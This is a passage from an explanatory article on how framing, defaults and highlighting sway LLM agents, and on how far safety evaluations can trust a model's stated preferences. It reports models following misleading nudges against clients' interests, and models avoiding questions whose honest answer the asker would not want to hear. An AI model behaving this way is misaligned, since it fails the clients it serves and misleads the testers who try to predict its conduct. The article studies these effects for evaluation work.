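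*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when a game offered one basket as a default, people accepted it 88% of the time and several models accepted it 99% to 100% of the time. When highlighting drew attention to a less useful prize, people followed the highlighting 57% of the time and most models did so 83% to 100% of the time.

Both nudges do more than redescribe the choice. Calling a basket the default doesn't change its contents, but a player may reasonably assume that someone had a reason for choosing it. Highlighting changed the choice itself, because it reduced the points deducted for revealing a cell from three to one.

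Following a nudge can also help. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), made the basket with the most prizes in total the default, which was usually a good choice. GPT-4o mini earned about 143 points without the default and 180 with it, compared with 161 and 175 for people. When the nudge was instead a randomly chosen basket suggested at the start, people earned 172 points and the models earned between 137 and 159. A model that accepts whatever a site proposes does well only if those proposals serve the client's interests.

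### From poor choices to real losses

These experiments don't measure how much money clients have lost. Bakshi and colleagues state that they observed recommendations, not outcomes. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated clients who always follow the advice. In the shopping experiments, nobody paid for the products, and in the basket game, 30 points were worth one cent.

To measure a real loss, a researcher would need to know what the model advised or bought, whether the client accepted it, and what would have happened if the same choice had been described differently. A company that runs a shopping or advice agent could find out the last of these by randomly varying the description the agent reads.

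### What can a client do?

#### State an objective

Models generally follow explicit instructions well. In the mock shop, the newest models made almost no mistakes when the client specified a budget, a colour or a brand. The MIT Media Lab tested 17 shopping agents in over 80,000 experiments and found that stated preferences, such as a tight budget, "act almost like hard rules".

A client can state an objective in a sentence or two, but a model can follow it too literally. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a ticket with an extremely long layover. Stating an objective also doesn't remove other influences on the model's choice. When Allouah and colleagues told agents that the client was sensitive to price, the agents gave more weight to price but still favoured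 options in certain positions. Telling them to ignore position made no significant difference.

#### Supply example choices

Clients can also show a model what they want through examples of their choices. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received that person's instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

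| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from expected utility. Using choices therefore takes little effort, but the advantage over instructions is also small. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of people correctly picked the method that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than guessing.

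When a model learns a client's preferences from example choices, it also picks up any effect the wording had on those choices. The same client may seem cautious if the examples describe only gains, but bold if they describe only losses. Examples that present the same choice both ways would show whether the client has a preference that the model can safely follow.

#### Require agreement before acting

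A client can also tell an agent to act only if it reaches the same decision under several equivalent descriptions. This would stop the trader in the opening example. An agent that values the ticket at 480 under one description and 520 under another would sell only for 520 or more and buy only for 480 or less. But it would also turn down an offer of 510, which might have been a good one. This check also can't catch a mistake that the model makes under every description, such as taking too little risk for this client.

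Random variation makes the rule harder to apply. If the agent asks only once under each description, a model will often give different answers even when the wording doesn't affect it. Asking ten times under each and comparing the majority answers would be more reliable, but it takes 20 calls. This can be cheap when the answers are short. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $60 for 28,000 requests in one test, or roughly 4 cents for 20. Switching to a reasoning model that resists nudges could cost 30 to 100 times as much as using a standard one, according to an estimate Dolan reports.

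When the answers disagree, the agent can ask the client. The closest evidence comes from another test by Bakshi and colleagues, in which a client's answer about risk differed by one level from their previous answer. When the models gave advice immediately, the share they recommended putting in stocks moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the share moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the models responded slightly more strongly than they had without the question.

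Warning the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well than having them ask a clarifying question. The warning roughly halved the unwanted changes in their recommendations, but it also halved their response to changes that clients confirmed. In the main experiment, it raised the recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk. The clarifying question had an advantage, because the scripted replies made clear what the client meant, whereas real clients may not know why their answer changed.

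## How far can evaluations rely on a model's stated choices?

Before a model goes into use, testers may ask it hypothetical questions, such as whether it would lie to save a sick child, and predict its behaviour from the answers. This works only if the model gives the same answer when the tester describes the choice differently. Otherwise, the tester can't tell which answer predicts what the model will do. The answer must also reflect a general priority, such as kindness over honesty, that still guides the model in real tasks.

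### How a change of frame can reverse a ranking

Suppose a tester asks two models to choose between a cautious plan and a risky one, 100 times under each of two equivalent descriptions. The table shows how often each model picks the cautious plan.

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Y | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

A tester who used only the gain wording would report that X is more cautious by 15 points, while one who used only the loss wording would report that Y is more cautious by 20 points. Averaging the results doesn't resolve this, because X has the higher average if more than 57% of the questions use the gain wording, and otherwise Y does.

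Real models come close to this pattern. When Chandramouli and Gernand gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash no cards to read, the two models took the safe option about equally often under gain wording, but Gemini took it far more often than GPT-4.1 under loss wording.

The language of the questions can also affect a model's choices. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 forced-choice dilemmas about values into English moved the choice probabilities of eight models by 15 to 26 percentage points on average and reversed between two and six answers.

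### Abstract priorities and concrete dilemmas

Many evaluations compare a model's general answers about values with its choices in described situations. Researchers call the answers stated preferences and the choices revealed preferences, although both usually come from hypothetical questions.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' answers to abstract questions about values with their choices in specific dilemmas, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and protection. In the abstract questions, each model said which of two values should generally take priority. In 3,000 dilemmas, it chose between two actions, for instance as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another language model had already labelled the values each action served, so every choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others.

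Each model had two rankings of the same 16 values, which the researchers compared using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With 16 values, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty. The researchers also varied whether the model could answer "equal" or "it depends".

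| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The explanation is that Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. Suppose a model firmly ranks privacy above creativity but has no general preference between privacy and justice. If it is forced to choose between privacy and justice, it picks one arbitrarily, and that pick affects the ranking as much as its firm preference does. If it can answer "it depends" instead, only the firm preference affects the ranking. The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions.

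Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas leaves too few decisions to rank some models' values reliably. A model that is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 60 decisions from which to rank 16 values. Some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70%. With so few decisions, the ranking is mostly noise, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence about whether a model acts against its stated values. The correlation of 0.7 is also limited, because it covers only the comparisons in which the model stated a preference in the abstract.

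The answer format also affected whether more capable models seemed more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, those with higher scores tended to have more closely matching rankings when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). When all questions forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2, which could easily be due to chance.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own abstract ranking and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the two rankings closer together, and it moved them further apart in the Claude models.

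### Which shifts are inconsistencies?

A concrete dilemma contains details that a general question leaves out, so a model may have good reason to answer the two differently. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, show how easily a test can mix the effects of these details with the effects of rewording. They wrote 23 base questions about general principles and tested ten paraphrases of each. They also wrote 124 concrete cases in which each option matched one of the competing principles.

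GPT-4.1 answered yes to a base question about whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching cases, where it controlled a self-driving car, it swerved to save five pedestrians if this meant hitting one other person, but not if it meant hitting two. Gu and colleagues count the second decision as a deviation from the stated principle. But the model had agreed only that sacrificing one life for five was acceptable, so it could consistently refuse to sacrifice two, although someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would swerve in both cases.

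The shift is the absolute difference between the share of a model's answers that favour a principle in the base questions and the share in the cases. For example, if 9 of 11 base answers and 5 of 10 case answers favour it, the shift is |0.50 − 0.82| = 0.32. The average shift was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Chance alone could produce a sizeable part of the measured shift, because each base question had only about five cases. If a model had a 70% chance of favouring the principle in every case, whatever the question, the measured shift would still average about 0.2. The study does not report how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, which would show how much of the shift is real.

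A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives more weight to answers that appear in the cases but were rare or absent in the base questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, from which Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT's internal principles more deeply. But both measures use the same counts of answers, so neither can separate internal principles from outward behaviour. The second is also very sensitive to a single answer. Under their formula, a fall of 30 points gives a score of 0.63 if all 11 base answers favoured the principle, but only 0.14 if 10 of them did.

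The larger problem is that the cases differ from one another in six ways, and only one of these is a change of description.

| What changes | Example | Is it the same choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 100 people are saved, or 200 people die | Yes, if 300 people are infected |
| Stakes | Swerving hits one person, or two | No, a second person is hurt |
| Probability | Swerving hits two people for certain, or with a 50% chance | No, the odds differ |
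| Social information | The prompt adds that most players chose the gamble | The payoffs are the same, but there is a new fact |
| Role | You received the better free gift, or another customer did | No, the model judges its own advantage in one case and someone else's in the other |
| Gender | Peter chooses between two women, or Kate between two men | No, although incomes and looks stay the same |

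Even the wording pair depends on an assumption, because the text doesn't give the number of people infected and the reader has to infer it from the description of the gamble. The gender pair is a reasonable test for stereotypes, because a tester may want the answer to stay the same when only the names and genders change. But a model that changes its answer fails a standard of fairness without violating description invariance. Gu and colleagues report their scores by topic, not by type of change, so it is unclear how much of the average shift comes from wording.

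Some of the base questions also aren't about the model's own priorities. One is about whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model is told that it is Peter and must say whom it likes. A model can answer that most people put looks first and then play Peter as someone who doesn't, without contradicting itself.

### Do forced choices create the instability they measure?

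Gu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context may help in changing situations but do harm in legal judgments, where people expect consistency. A tester can allow for this by deciding in advance which details should affect the answer.

Another objection is that some of the instability comes from forcing the model to choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the base questions in most categories, even though the prompts demanded a choice, and Gu and colleagues excluded it from the comparison. A model that complies must choose even when it favors neither principle. A small change in wording can then change its answer, and the tester records an inconsistent preference when the model had no preference.

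Forcing models to choose may also reveal biases that an evaluation would miss if it accepted "it depends" as an answer. Developers train models to avoid taking sides, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that models that sound neutral still show leanings when they have to choose.

Asking the same question in both formats can help show which explanation is right. Suppose a model says that privacy and justice matter equally. If it is indifferent, its forced choices should split roughly evenly or follow the order and wording of the options. If it picks privacy 95% of the time in both orders and under every wording, it clearly leans toward privacy despite its neutral answer. "It depends" is a sensible reply to an abstract question but is harder to justify in a dilemma that states all the relevant facts. When a model gives this reply, a tester can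 ask what the answer depends on, supply that fact and repeat the original question.

The right test format also depends on how people will use the model. If the model can hand a difficult decision to a person, the test should let it do so. If the software always requires an action, a forced choice is closer to real use, even when the model has no strong preference.

The human ratings that companies use in training are also affected by wording, so they don't offer a neutral standard. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues surveyed 15 people and found that rewording two requests moved their average harmfulness rating by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The rewording also wasn't perfectly neutral, since one version asked how to find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and the other left that phrase out.

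### From answers to conduct

A model can answer consistently under every wording and still act differently when given a task. Several recent experiments have compared models' stated priorities with other kinds of decisions.

Yamin and colleagues had four models diagnose patients or defer the decision, and separately asked them how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The reported weights, combined with the models' own probability estimates, matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions. Weights inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the researchers fitted the inferred weights to the same decisions. But the weights reported by GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting matched its decisions less often than picking at random among the three possible actions, which would match a third of the time.

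The decisions changed with the prompt, so they were not a fixed standard either. When the researchers added a probability of illness, the models deferred less and the inferred weights changed substantially, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 choice tasks, ten established and five new, with three games about shared money and resources. Three open-weight models valued another player's payoff about as much as their own in the choice tasks, such as dividing money, but gave it almost no weight in the games. The estimated preferences therefore predicted lower final-round earnings than the models' actual choices produced.

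This result doesn't necessarily mean that the models contradicted themselves. The game prompts disclosed the fixed rule that the other player followed, so a model may have had less reason to care about that player's earnings. But the result does show that testers should not rely on the choice tasks alone to predict behaviour in games. When Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, preferences estimated from one game generally matched those from another game better than preferences from the choice tasks did, especially for money and the environment.

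#### When the model has to do what it chooses

The payoffs in these games were still imaginary tokens. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a case like the self-driving car is just another hypothetical question. They gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and required each model to start on the task it picked. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. A tester who only asked whether the model values honesty could easily miss this avoidance.

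In experiments with people, real payments encourage honest choices because people want the money. Having to perform the chosen task works the same way only if it matters to the model which task it performs, and this is uncertain. Even with this requirement, position bias remained large in several models. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask for the same choices without the requirement, so their experiment cannot show how much it changed the answers.

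Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes make models work harder. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking.

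Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is consistent with chance (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work done from the same prompt without the appeal, so the models were able to produce better work. Some outcomes did affect the quality of their work, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

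The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, or they may prefer an outcome without treating it as a reason to write better. Either way, the fitted utilities predicted other answers to the same kind of question very well but barely predicted the quality of the work.

### What an evaluation should report

The evidence supports five additions to an evaluation that relies on stated choices:

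- Ask each question under several equivalent frames, with the options in both orders. This guards against a ranking of models that holds under only one wording.
- Repeat identical prompts to obtain a baseline. This guards against mistaking random variation for a framing effect. In the example with models X and Y, 100 runs per frame put X's gap of 40 points between about 29 and 51, while Y's gap of 5 points could easily be zero.
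- Give the range across frames beside the average. X's average of 70% describes its behaviour under neither wording, and the range of 50% to 90% makes this visible. Ranges also widen by chance as the number of frames grows, so the baseline should include the range from repeating a single frame equally often. A claim that one model is more cautious than another is safest when it holds in every frame.
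- Let the model express indifference, and report how often it does. This guards against reading an arbitrary pick as a value. Running a forced-choice version as well guards against the opposite mistake of accepting an evasive answer as indifference. If neutral answers are common, the report should say how many decisions remain behind each ranking.
- Compare the answers with choices that have consequences. This guards against predicting conduct from answers that predict only other answers. If a model says it would report an error even at the cost of missing a deadline, the tester can give it a task in a closed test environment that contains such an error and such a deadline. The task should also come in several equivalent descriptions, since wording may affect what the model does as well as what it says.
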